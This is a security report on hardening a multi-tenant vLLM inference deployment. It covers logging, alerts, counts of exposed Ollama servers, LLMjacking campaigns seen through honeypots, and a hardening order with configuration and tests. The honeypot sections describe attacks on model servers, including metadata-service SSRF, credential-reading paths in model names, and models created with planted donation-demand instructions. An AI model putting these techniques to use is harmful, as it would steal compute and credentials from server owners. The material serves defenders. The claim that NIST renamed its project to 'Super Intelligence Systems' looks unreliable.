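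Engineers may need the exact prompts to reproduce a crash or a corrupted answer, and investigators may need them to see how an attacker got in. But a log of full prompts would soon contain far more confidential material than the GPU ever holds at one time. Everyone with access to the log could read it, and a court might order the firm to hand it over.

For a law firm's data, it is better not to store prompts by default. If the customer agrees to some storage, the gateway can encrypt each prompt with a public key and delete it after, say, a week. The matching private key stays offline until investigators need it, so a thief who copies the stored prompts can't read them. vLLM's request log can also include prompts at its most detailed level, so the firm should turn that level off after debugging.

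### Logs that survive a break-in

An intruder with enough rights on a machine can delete or rewrite any log stored there. Each node should therefore send its log entries to another machine immediately, through an account that can add entries but not read, change or delete them. The nginx proxy's log is safer if the proxy runs on its own machine.

The log server can also include a hash of the previous entry in each new one, which makes later changes detectable if a recent hash is stored elsewhere. An attacker who controls a node can still send false entries or stop sending them. If each node sends a short message every minute, a missing message can trigger an alert.

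### Alerts while the server is running

Runtime detection flags behaviour that a healthy server wouldn't show. Sysdig recommends several rules for Falco, an open-source tool that monitors system calls. One of them fires when a container contacts the cloud metadata service. Such a rule would have caught the first request in the LMDeploy attack, even if the inference server had logged nothing. On the example firm's nodes, vLLM never needs the metadata service, so any contact with it deserves investigation.

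Sysdig also suggests alerts for connections to private or loopback addresses, which it says should never occur in normal operation. But the processes in a two-node vLLM deployment constantly use such addresses to communicate, so the firm should exclude those known connections and keep alerts for everything else, such as an attempt to reach a database. It can also monitor which programs the server starts. vLLM may start compilers while it loads a model, but it has no reason to open a command shell an hour later.

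OSG repeats NVIDIA's advice to monitor GPUs for memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the GPU replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare. A sudden rise in any of these may mean that a card is failing or that someone is attacking its memory with Rowhammer.

An alert doesn't stop the request that triggered it. If a server still allows IMDSv1, the attacker may have the credentials before anyone reads the alert. The response should therefore be partly automatic, cutting the node off from the network, revoking its cloud credentials and leaving it running so that investigators can examine its memory. The example firm's model needs both nodes, so isolating one stops the whole service. The firm should decide in advance which alerts justify an outage.

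## How many inference servers are open to the internet, and what happens to them?

Published counts of Ollama servers on the public internet range from 1,139 to about 300,000, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Ollama gets most of the attention because it has no built-in login and identifies itself to anyone who connects to port 11434.

Many of the counts come from search engines for internet-connected devices. These engines regularly contact addresses across the internet and store the replies, so a researcher can look up every address that answered like an Ollama server. Cisco searched one such engine, Shodan, in September 2025, and *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter article by insecurestack, reports a Shodan search from April 2026. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) used a similar engine called FOFA.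 *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives a later Shodan figure and cites a 362-day study by Xu and colleagues.

Other researchers ran their own scans. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) uses LeakIX's own scanner. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a scan by the security company Intruder, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in May. Intruder searched public logs of web certificates for host names that suggested AI services, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". Cyera's advisory on the Ollama memory leak, CVE-2026-7482, gives the highest figure but doesn't explain how Cyera counted.

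| When | Source | Ollama servers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2025 | Hou and colleagues | 155,423 | Entries in FOFA's index |
| September 2025 | Cisco | 1,139 | Shodan entries on port 11434 that mention Ollama |
| Over 293 days | SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| Over 362 days | Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 152,137 | Running total of endpoints |
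| February 2026 | LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers that required no login |
| April 2026 | insecurestack | Over 25,000 | Shodan entries labelled as Ollama |
| May 2026 | Marr | Over 5,200 | Servers found through their host names |
| May 2026 | Cyera | About 300,000 | Not stated |
| By September 2026 | Elzer and colleagues | Nearly 20,000 | Shodan entries labelled as Ollama |

### Servers seen once and servers that stay

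A running total can be many times larger than the number of servers online at any moment. Suppose 10,000 servers are online at any time, and each one goes offline after 30 days and a new one replaces it. A one-day scan would find 10,000 servers, while a 293-day scan would find about 108,000.

SentinelLABS's data show this kind of turnover. The scanners saw 36% of the hosts only once, and these hosts accounted for less than 1% of all observations. Another 13%, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76%.

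The same data suggest that roughly 24,700 hosts were online at once, on average. This estimate divides SentinelLABS's 7.23 million observations by the 293 days they cover, and assumes that the scanners recorded each reachable host about once a day. SentinelLABS doesn't state how often it scanned, but once a day fits its other figures, because the 23,000 persistent hosts would then have been seen on an average of about 240 of the 293 days. The estimate is also close to insecurestack's count from Shodan. An undated post by Hive Security attributes a lower figure to Censys, just over 10,600.

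Even the running total may overstate the number of machines. Internet scans normally distinguish hosts by IP address, and home internet providers occasionally change their customers' addresses, so one home computer could be counted as several hosts. SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on telecom networks, which include home connections.

The four cloud providers LeakIX names host only about a third of the 12,269 exposed servers in its data, and hobbyists also rent cloud servers. The number of servers at cloud providers is therefore weak evidence for LeakIX's claim that the exposed servers are not hobbyists' machines.

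### Did exposure grow 22-fold in seven months?

insecurestack compares its 25,000 with Cisco's 1,139. It accepts that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama, but argues that this can't explain a 22-fold increase. However, Hou and colleagues had found 155,423 Ollama entries in FOFA five months before Cisco's count. Cisco's figure was therefore probably far too low to serve as a starting point.

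The two Shodan searches also differed, although insecurestack describes them as the same. Cisco's example query looks for the word "Ollama" in replies from port 11434, while insecurestack used Shodan's product label, which doesn't depend on a particular port. Elzer and colleagues later found nearly 20,000 servers with that label, so the count seems to have fallen since April 2026.

FOFA may keep listing servers after they have gone offline, which could be one reason its total is so much higher than Shodan's.

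Some entries may not be Ollama servers. Ollama is a Go program with its own web server, but many of the servers Cisco identified as Ollama reported their web server as Uvicorn, which runs Python programs. Cisco treated this as further evidence that they ran Ollama, but it is better evidence that a Python program was responding. That program may have been a proxy in front of Ollama, something unrelated to Ollama or a honeypot. Elzer and colleagues' honeypot, for example, is a Python program that imitates Ollama on port 11434, so a scan could easily count it as an exposed server.

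### How many of the servers answer a prompt?

Cisco sent each of the 1,139 servers a simple sum, and 214 (18.8%) had a working model and answered. The rest were reachable without a login but had no model. A stranger could not have used them straight away but might have been able to install one.

Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,200 servers that listed a model, and 1,652 (31%) answered. Marr presents this as a rise from Cisco's 18%, but the two percentages aren't comparable because Cisco's total includes servers without a model. Excluding those servers would raise Cisco's figure to nearly 100%.

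The 31% can't be applied to the other counts either. A server with a certificate and a descriptive host name was probably set up more carefully than one with only an IP address, and may be more likely to have a proxy that checks logins. Hou and colleagues found that more than 210,000 of the 320,102 AI services in their study had no valid domain name, so Intruder's method would have missed most of those. A server that failed to answer "Hello" didn't necessarily require a login, because its model might have been too slow to load or too big for the machine's memory.

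insecurestack asked 254 servers in the European Union which models were in memory, and only 8 to 12% had one loaded at any given time. The article describes these as the servers actively running a model. But Ollama can load an installed model when a request arrives, so many of the others were probably usable after a wait.

### How many vLLM servers are exposed?

Hou and colleagues counted 6,077 vLLM servers in April 2025, about one for every 26 Ollama servers. They searched for servers on port 8000 with "vLLM" in a web page's title. This probably missed many servers, because vLLM is an API server and has no home page of its own. Some may be among the 4,526 entries listed under FastAPI, the Python framework vLLM uses. The search would also miss any vLLM server moved to another port.

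The figure is also more than a year and a half old, and it doesn't show how many servers required a key. Even a server with a key might have accepted requests without it through `/invocations`. The number of vLLM servers that strangers can use online today is unknown. It is probably much smaller than the number for Ollama, because companies tend to run vLLM in data centres behind a gateway. But a single vLLM server with eight large GPUs is worth far more to a thief than a laptop running Ollama.

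### What does advertising tool calling prove?

More than 48% of the hosts in SentinelLABS's data advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS says these hosts can run code and reach outside systems, and considers this the most serious risk it found.

The 48% comes from the metadata Ollama returns when a client requests information about a model. This metadata lists what the model supports, such as "completion", "tools" or "vision". The "tools" label means the model can write a correctly formatted request to use a tool. The program that sent the prompt then has to run the tool. If a stranger sends an Ollama server a prompt with a tool called `read_file`, the server returns a request to read a file, and the stranger's own program would have to carry it out. A laptop would show the same label if its owner had downloaded a popular model and never connected it to anything.

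Callers to a honeypot run by Elzer and colleagues offered it tools for reading and writing files. An ordinary Ollama server would not have read or changed its host's files in response. The callers may have been testing whether the model could control an AI agent on their own machines.

The risk is much greater when a stranger can reach the application that runs the tools. Marr found 92 servers without a login among more than 2,650 running Flowise, a program for building AI workflows. One stored many credentials, which a visitor might have been able to use through the server's tools without seeing them. Another had tools for writing files and running code.

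Some of the Ollama servers' replies to "Hello" also included descriptions of the servers. One described a connection to a company's cloud management systems. That suggests what the owner had written in the system prompt, but a model can generate such a statement without any connection to those systems.

### The trade in stolen access

LLMjacking means using or reselling someone else's model access without permission. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an operation that the security company Pillar observed through honeypots in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots scanned the internet for AI servers. Other machines then tested the servers by trying placeholder keys such as `sk-test`, listing the models and checking the quality of the answers. On average, these tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel link the testing machines to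 a marketplace called silver.inc, which sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price.

The honeypots recorded 35,000 sessions, an average of 972 a day. That implies a period of 36 days, although HackingPassion gives 40. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a group looking for MCP servers, which connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel consider this group separate from this operation.

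The delay of two to eight hours suggests that the testers followed public scan results, but it doesn't show that any server they tested was put up for sale. Cohen and Fogel make a good case that the marketplace existed and that machines linked to it tested exposed servers, but they name no victims.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them in eleven days, beginning on 28 December. The requests were for more than 73 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and contained harmless questions such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks the sender was looking for misconfigured proxies that would give free access to commercial models. It attributes the activity to a professional attacker because both addresses had previously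 been used to exploit other software.

A second campaign used Ollama's model download function to make the honeypots contact outside addresses, a form of SSRF. The attacks came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, but 99% of them shared one technical fingerprint. GreyNoise thinks the attackers were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

The Pillar and GreyNoise studies may partly describe the same people. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses lies in the block of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel attribute to silver.inc, and the dates overlap. Adding the two session counts could count one operation twice.

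### What visitors do on an open Ollama server

The most detailed honeypot results come from Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark. They ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days from 29 June 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The servers received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses:

| Type of request | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the version or the models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
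| Running a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The median address sent two or three requests to a honeypot, while the busiest sent 63,690 to one of them. As in GreyNoise's data, a few persistent machines produced much of the traffic, so the number of sessions is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

The prompts were mostly tests too. About 60% of those sent to the main text-generation endpoint were simple arithmetic. Others asked the server to reverse a string of random letters, which a real model can attempt but a honeypot with stored answers can't. Only 19 prompts asked for plainly harmful material, such as a drug recipe.

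A small number of requests were clear attacks. Callers put file paths in model names to try to read passwords and cloud credentials, and used internal addresses to reach the cloud metadata service. Some tried to install cryptocurrency miners. In another 27 requests, callers tried to create models with instructions that asked for a Bitcoin donation. If those had worked on a real server, its users might have received the demand from a model they trusted.

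One visitor tried many attacks in quick succession and labelled them with CVE numbers, some of which didn't exist or belonged to unrelated flaws. That looks like an automated tool trying everything on a list without first checking what the server was vulnerable to.

The honeypots had no language model behind them, so they could not show what a thief would do with a working one. Visitors who noticed the fake answers may have left. The honeypots also had no real credentials to steal and no other machines to attack. Elzer and colleagues saw no attempts to gain higher privileges or spread to other machines, but they note that their design largely ruled these out.

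Honeypots also record only attackers who scan widely. Someone targeting the example firm would not attack a decoy at a Danish university. The evidence about vLLM is even weaker, because most of these decoys imitated Ollama. But attackers can use much of the same software against both. Elzer and colleagues received 60,949 requests for `/v1/models`, a path that vLLM also uses, and Pillar saw attackers look for OpenAI-compatible servers on vLLM's default port.

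Pillar, GreyNoise, Intruder and Cyera all sell security products or services, so they benefit if readers think the danger is large. Their definitions therefore deserve checking. But the Danish study, which has no such conflict of interest, also found constant scanning and frequent tests of whether models would answer. GreyNoise also played down one of the campaigns it reported.

Operators can base alerts on some of these results. A request with the key `sk-test` is a good warning sign, because no real customer of the example firm would use that key. An alert for the prompt "hi", the most common in GreyNoise's data, would go off too often to be useful.

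### What does LLMjacking cost the victim?

None of these studies identifies a victim with a confirmed financial loss. The likely cost depends on who charges for the tokens.

On a self-hosted server, the owner pays for the GPUs whether or not anyone uses them. A thief takes capacity from customers and adds to the electricity bill. If the server forwards requests to a commercial model, the owner pays for every token the thief uses.

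If a thief stole the law firm's key and used its whole allowance of 2,000 tokens per second, they would use about 173 million tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, the example firm would charge the law firm about $346 more a day. If the same tokens went to a commercial model at a hypothetical $15 per million, the extra cost would be about $2,600 a day. Without a quota, only the server's capacity or the provider's own spending limit would cap the loss.

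This difference in price explains why attackers look for routes to commercial models. According to Marr, Intruder's scan found 518 models on Ollama servers that passed requests to well-known commercial or other large models. Elzer and colleagues' honeypots received more than 9,600 prompts for models that Ollama runs through a cloud service. The open LiteLLM gateways that Wiz found attract attackers for the same reason.

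A reseller who pays nothing for the tokens can sell them at a 60% discount and keep nearly all of the revenue. Others would therefore still have a strong incentive to continue if one marketplace were prosecuted.

### Missing logins and unpatched flaws

Most of the exposure comes from configuration. LeakIX found 12,269 servers without a login, and roughly 1,000 of them (8%) ran a version with CVE-2024-37032, an old flaw that lets an attacker run code. The other 92% did not have that flaw, but anyone could still use their models, and could probably also delete models or create new ones with their own instructions. insecurestack confirmed on its own server that Ollama deletes a model without requiring credentials.

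LLMjacking an open server requires no software flaw, but reading the host's files or taking over the machine usually does. In Elzer and colleagues' data, requests that ran a model outnumbered those with file paths or web addresses in model names by more than 500 to one. The rarer attacks could do much more damage because one success might give the attacker the host's cloud credentials.

LeakIX points out that a missing login also makes later flaws worse. The fix for the Ollama memory leak appeared only on 25 February 2026, so most of the servers LeakIX counted that month probably had the flaw, even those whose owners installed every update. Cyera's figure of 300,000 covers exposed servers and doesn't show how many still ran a vulnerable version in May.

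Operators also can't easily install updates fast enough to rely on them alone. More than 90% of sampled installations of one AI tool, which Marr doesn't name, had serious known flaws. A week later, somebody had found a new way to run code on the tool, and none of the installations had the fix. The attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy honeypot came about twelve and a half hours after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory list.

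LeakIX and Ollama's maintainers disagree about who should prevent this. The maintainers have rejected several proposals to add a login, and say Ollama should stay a simple HTTP service that operators can put behind a proxy. LeakIX responds that ordinary users don't set up proxies. It compares Ollama with MongoDB, a database that also required no login by default. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms.

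LeakIX's count leaves out servers behind a proxy that checks logins, so it doesn't support LeakIX's claim that nobody uses a proxy. But Intruder's figures do support LeakIX's view that defaults matter. Of more than 12,000 servers running Open WebUI, a chat interface that requires a login by default, only 24 (0.2%) lacked one. The comparison with Ollama's 31% isn't exact, since people install the two programs for different purposes, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the difference in defaults.

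LeakIX proposes that Ollama add a single setting for an API key and about 20 lines of code to check it. vLLM already has such a setting, but its key protects only some URL paths. A key would therefore help Ollama's users most if Ollama required it for every path whenever the server accepts connections from other machines.

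## In what order should a vLLM deployment be hardened?

Most of the servers in those scans were open because nobody had restricted access to them, and a patch doesn't fix that. The example firm should therefore control who can reach vLLM before dealing with flaws in the code. The table lists the main threats in each layer, marked with the initials of their STRIDE categories.

| Layer | Main threats | Controls | What remains |
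|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | **S** calls without a key; **R** a shared key hides the sender; **E** customers reach control functions | Path allowlist, one key per customer, gateway log | A stolen key works until the firm cancels it |
| Request processing | **I**, **E** SSRF and code execution; **D** small files that expand | Image fetching at the gateway, unused features off, media limits | Undiscovered flaws in image decoding |
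| Engine | **I** timing attacks and leaked answers; **T** corrupted answers; **D** one customer takes all the capacity | Cache salts and token quotas, or one instance per customer | On a shared instance, crashes and mixed-up answers |
| Inter-node links | **S**, **E** forged messages that run code; **I** readable tensors | Private network, firewall on each node, safer message formats | An attacker on one node can still attack the other |
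| Artefacts | **T** altered weights or templates; **E** code in model files and packages | Internal mirror, pinned hashes, safetensors, read-only storage | Backdoors that the publisher put in the weights |
| Host | **E** container escape; **I** stolen secrets; **R** erased logs | Restricted container, narrow cloud role, egress filtering, remote logs | Prompts in memory, and data hidden in answers |

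The engine has the most serious remaining risks. vLLM now warns that it doesn't isolate tenants who share a server process, and that salts reduce some risks but don't create a boundary between tenants. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* lists three flaws from 2026 that illustrate this. One could give the last request in a batch a copy of the first user's answer. Another let one faulty request for structured output shut down the engine for everybody. The third reopened the timing leak for GPT-OSS models because vLLM dropped the salt after a tool call.

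### An order of work

| Step | Who can exploit the gap until then | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take vLLM off public networks | Anyone on the internet | A firewall rule |
| 2. Forward named paths only | Anyone who can reach the gateway | A short nginx file |
| 3. Isolate internal ports | Any machine in the data centre | A private network and a firewall on each node |
| 4. Patch | Customers, and anyone with a stolen key | Testing and a restart |
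| 5. Restrict egress and credentials | Someone already running code on a node | A new way to deliver images and weights |
| 6. Set token quotas | Either customer | A small gateway program |
| 7. Separate the tenants | The other customer | A salt each, or sixteen more GPUs |
| 8. Verify artefacts | Whoever supplies a model or package | A mirror, and a review of each new version |

The first three steps come before patching because they take hours rather than days, work with any version, and limit who can reach undiscovered flaws. nginx blocked the `Host` header attack months before a fix existed. The gateway replaces request identifiers because the firm needs this for its logs, but doing so would also have blocked a later flaw. According to GitLab, that flaw let a caller reuse another caller's identifier on vLLM's `/score` and `/rerank` endpoints, so that vLLM ranked the victim's documents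 against the attacker's query.

Patching should come first if customers can already exploit a serious known flaw through a permitted path. For example, a firm serving a video model on vLLM before 0.14.1 should upgrade the same day.

Egress and credential controls come before quotas because the damage they prevent lasts longer. The firm can end an overload by cancelling a key, but an intruder who copies cloud credentials may keep using them after the firm has cleaned the node. This order assumes that the firm knows both of its customers. A service with open registration should set quotas before it accepts its first user.

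The gateway program that counts tokens can also add the salts, so the example firm should do both at once. A second instance is much more expensive, since sixteen more GPUs would cost about $280,000 a year at a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour. The example firm needs one if the law firm's contract promises that no other customer can affect the law firm's answers.

Verifying artefacts comes last because the firm uses a well-known model and rarely changes it. Pinning the container image by its hash takes a minute, though, and belongs with patching, since every upgrade brings new packages. For vLLM 0.33.0, PyPI has no record of where the files came from, and the project didn't upload them through Trusted Publishing. A matching hash therefore proves that the firm has the file PyPI listed, but not that vLLM's build system produced it.

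Pinning a model with vLLM's `--revision` option has also been unreliable. GitLab lists a flaw that could still let vLLM load code, weights or image processors from an unpinned version. The firm avoids this by serving a reviewed local copy with downloads turned off.

### The resulting configuration

The listing below is for the first node. It goes with the nginx configuration and container restrictions given earlier.

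```
# ---- /etc/vllm/node1.env: environment variables ----
# Keep traffic between the nodes on the private network
VLLM_HOST_IP=10.9.0.1
NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME=eth1
GLOO_SOCKET_IFNAME=eth1
# Only the gateway knows this key
VLLM_API_KEY=VLLM_KEY
# No downloads and no plugins
HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1
VLLM_PLUGINS=
# One answer per request, images up to 40 million pixels
VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES=1
VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS=40000000

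# ---- /etc/vllm/node1.yaml: for vllm serve --config ----
model: /models/reviewed
load-format: safetensors
chat-template: /models/reviewed/template.jinja
host: 10.0.0.5
port: 8000
# Two nodes, without Ray
tensor-parallel-size: 8
pipeline-parallel-size: 2
nnodes: 2
node-rank: 0
master-addr: 10.9.0.1
# The gateway fetches images, so vLLM needs no outside site
allowed-media-domains: [nowhere.invalid]
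limit-mm-per-prompt: '{"image": 8}'
# Length, concurrency and waiting queue
max-model-len: 131072
max-num-seqs: 64
max-num-queued-reqs: 128
max-num-queued-tokens: 400000
override-generation-config: '{"max_new_tokens": 4096}'

# ---- Network rules: the two nftables chains given earlier ----
# In: node 2 on any port, the gateway on 8000, administrators on 22
# Out: node 2 on any port, the mirror on 443, the log server on 6514
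# The firewall drops all other new connections
```

The second node uses its own address, `node-rank: 1` and `headless: true`, so it runs no API server and needs no rule for port 8000. Traffic from the gateway to vLLM is still unencrypted. If the firm adds the proxy that checks the gateway's certificate, `host` becomes `127.0.0.1` and the firewall rule changes to the proxy's port.

vLLM has had the two queue limits since *v0.29.0*. The 400,000-token limit is the sum of the two customers' caps on tokens in progress, so it should matter only if the gateway fails to enforce those caps. Before that release, vLLM could write its API key to the startup log, so a firm upgrading from an older version should replace the key.

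The deployment script should also refuse to start vLLM with `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE`, `--grpc-port`, `--trust-remote-code`, `--enable-prompt-embeds`, `--tool-server`, `--enable-scale-out` or `--trust-request-mm-kwargs`, none of which appear in the listing. `--trust-request-mm-kwargs` lets clients choose how vLLM loads images and video, which vLLM now forbids by default. GitLab reports that before this default, 74 extra bytes in a request raised memory use from 2,271 to 13,629 MiB on servers with certain Qwen models.

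Option names change between releases. For example, `--enable-scale-out` has replaced the variable `VLLM_ENABLE_SCALE_OUT_ENDPOINTS` for controlling the scale-out endpoints. The firm should compare its files with the output of `vllm serve --help=all` from the exact image it runs.

### Tests that show the controls work

Each test has to start from the attacker's position, because a firewall that blocks the internet may still admit a neighbouring machine.

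```bash
# From the internet, without a key: expect 404, then 401
curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' -X POST https://GATEWAY/invocations
curl -s -o /dev/null -w '%{http_code}\n' -X POST https://GATEWAY/v1/chat/completions

# From a neighbouring host: expect no open ports
nmap -Pn -p- --min-rate 1000 10.0.0.5 10.9.0.1

# From the neighbouring host, then inside the vLLM container: expect time-outs
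curl -m 5 -X POST http://10.0.0.5:8000/invocations
curl -m 5 https://example.com
```

The `-p-` option makes nmap scan all 65,535 TCP ports. By default, nmap scans only 1,000 common ones and could easily miss vLLM's randomly chosen ports. If the neighbouring host gets any HTTP status from port 8000, even 401, the firewall has let the request through.

The firm also needs to test that a chat request with the right key returns 200, because a server that is switched off would pass every test above. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* lists 401 for a missing key and 403 for a wrong one, while the example nginx configuration returns 401 for both.

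| Control | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Image limits | Send a blank image of 41 million pixels | The server refuses it |
| Image fetching | Send the address of a test site that redirects to a private address | Only the gateway visits the site, and it doesn't follow the redirect |
| Token quotas | Send 60,000-token prompts as the insurer and short ones as the law firm | The insurer gets some 429 responses, and the law firm's wait barely changes |
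| Cache salts | Send a new 2,000-token text twice as the law firm, then once as the insurer | The second request is fast and the third is slow |
| Read-only model | Try to create a file in `/models/reviewed` from inside the container | The system refuses |
| Pinned artefacts | Change one byte in a test copy of the model | The deployment script refuses to load it |
| Logging | Send one request and search for its identifier | It appears in both nginx's and vLLM's logs |

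For the quota test, the firm should watch KV cache use as well as waiting times. Nicolas Richard sent a burst of requests from one tenant to two vLLM workers. Without caps, both caches stayed at nearly 100% throughout the burst. With caps, they peaked below 20%, and vLLM preempted no requests.

The firm should repeat all the tests after every upgrade. The tests cover only the routes they were written for, so passing them doesn't rule out a new endpoint or an unknown flaw.

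### A workstation, a company service and a public API

| Step | Single-user workstation | Internal company service | Public multi-tenant API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take vLLM off public networks | Essential | Essential | Essential; only the gateway is public |
| Forward named paths only | Unnecessary | Essential | Essential |
| Isolate internal ports | Essential, with a local firewall | Essential | Essential |
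| Patch | With other software updates | Within days for flaws users can reach | Within days, sometimes hours |
| Restrict egress and credentials | Useful | Essential | Essential |
| Set token quotas | Unnecessary | A simple cap per team | Essential |
| Separate tenants | Unnecessary | A salt per team | A salt per customer; separate instances for sensitive work |
| Verify artefacts | Essential | Essential | Essential |

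On a workstation, the user should start vLLM with `--host 127.0.0.1`, since it otherwise listens on every network interface. The firewall is still necessary because PyTorch may open its own port. The greatest danger is probably a malicious model file, because people who experiment at home download many models and often keep passwords and private documents on the same machine.

An internal service needs a login for each employee, so that people who leave the company lose their access. Cache salts matter if the personnel or legal department shares a server with everyone else.

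The operator of a public API has to assume that some customers are attackers, and needs a gateway that counts tokens for thousands of accounts. KServe's *LLMInferenceService with Inference Gateway Extension (IGW)* shows how to do this with Envoy AI Gateway, which counts input and output tokens and can set a quota for each user and model.

In *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms*, Cunningham (2026) goes further and gives each tenant a share of token throughput, KV cache and simultaneous requests. The same shares determine when the platform adds servers. Allocating cache as well as tokens addresses a weakness of token buckets, which don't limit how long a request holds memory.

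### What official guidance leaves out

The official document closest to the firm's situation is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, by America's National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in five countries. It is for organisations running AI systems that someone else developed, according to CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). It appeared in April 2024, before vLLM had cache salts and before anyone had published the vLLM flaws described above, so an operator can't use it to find out which paths lack a key check or which internal ports accept pickle.

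Later documents from the same agencies have other subjects:

- CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced guidance on the data that organisations use to train and run AI. This is relevant to the firm's logs and model files, but much less so to its scheduler.
- The NSA's supply-chain guidance covers six components, including models, software and infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. It suggests questions for vendors. The firm could add one about which vLLM version a product contains.
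- CISA (2026) and its partners published guidance on AI agents in May. The example firm would need it only if it offered tools.

NIST, the American standards institute, is developing control overlays for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of security controls adapted from a general catalogue for a particular use. The planned uses include generative AI, but NIST is developing the overlays one at a time. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. NIST has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, and the project's page still describes the overlays as future work.

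OWASP's 2025 Top 10 for LLM applications includes "unbounded consumption" and supply-chain risks, which correspond to the firm's quotas and artefact checks. Most of the other entries, such as prompt injection and misinformation, concern the model or the application around it. The list has no entry for unprotected control endpoints or messages between GPU nodes.

These documents are still useful in contracts and audits. The insurer's auditor may well ask for a NIST control by number, and the firm can cite its path allowlist as evidence of access control. vLLM's *Security* page is far more specific about settings.

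### Patching when an upgrade may change the answers

Operators have good reason to hesitate before upgrading. Luu reports that vLLM 0.20.0, released in May 2026, needed two emergency patches within days. One problem broke GPT-OSS models split across several of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and the other severely slowed DeepSeek V4 on another NVIDIA system. vLLM's automated tests had missed both problems. vLLM had earlier released 0.18.1 partly to restore accuracy in a compressed Qwen model.

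An old version can also give wrong answers. vLLM 0.29.0 fixes a silent corruption bug with pipeline parallelism, which the example firm uses across its two nodes. The same release replaced the code that runs most models and dropped ten old model designs, so upgrading could correct the answers on one server but stop another from starting.

Since the trouble with 0.20.0, vLLM has tested every release candidate for speed and accuracy. In July the tests covered 17 combinations of model and hardware on four types of GPU. None of those types has 80 gigabytes of memory, as the firm's GPUs do, so the firm has to test its own combination.

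It could send the same set of questions to the old and new versions and compare the scores. Comparing the exact wording would produce many false alarms, because harmless rounding can change it. The number of questions matters. If the model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 90% accuracy and 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two versions is about 3 percentage points, so the firm could reliably detect only a drop of about 6 points. With 2,000 questions, it could detect a drop of about 2 points. Using the same questions for both versions usually makes the comparison somewhat more sensitive. The firm should also measure the time to first token and total throughput under a normal load.

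A full test may take days, which is too long for some flaws. For each advisory, the firm should check whether a customer could trigger the flaw through the chat path with the features the firm has turned on. If so, it should block the attack at the gateway or turn off the affected feature the same day, then upgrade after a short test. Otherwise the fix can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. The firm can accept an urgent fix that slows the server slightly, but not one that causes wrong answers.

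The firm won't get advance warning of security flaws in vLLM. Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced that only distributors of open-source operating systems would receive it. The firm could instead pay a vendor to maintain an older version. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Version 3.3.1 release notes* describe one such update, with security fixes, bug fixes and minor improvements. The model's answers are then less likely to change unexpectedly, but the firm depends on the vendor to apply each fix.

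With only one copy of the model, the firm has to stop the service to upgrade, and stop it again if it needs to roll back. Loading the weights takes at least 11 minutes each time. The firm should keep the old container image and settings ready, and rent a second set of GPUs for the test if it can. If it has already bought a second instance to separate its customers, it can upgrade the insurer's instance first and leave the law firm's on the old version until the new version has run for a few days.
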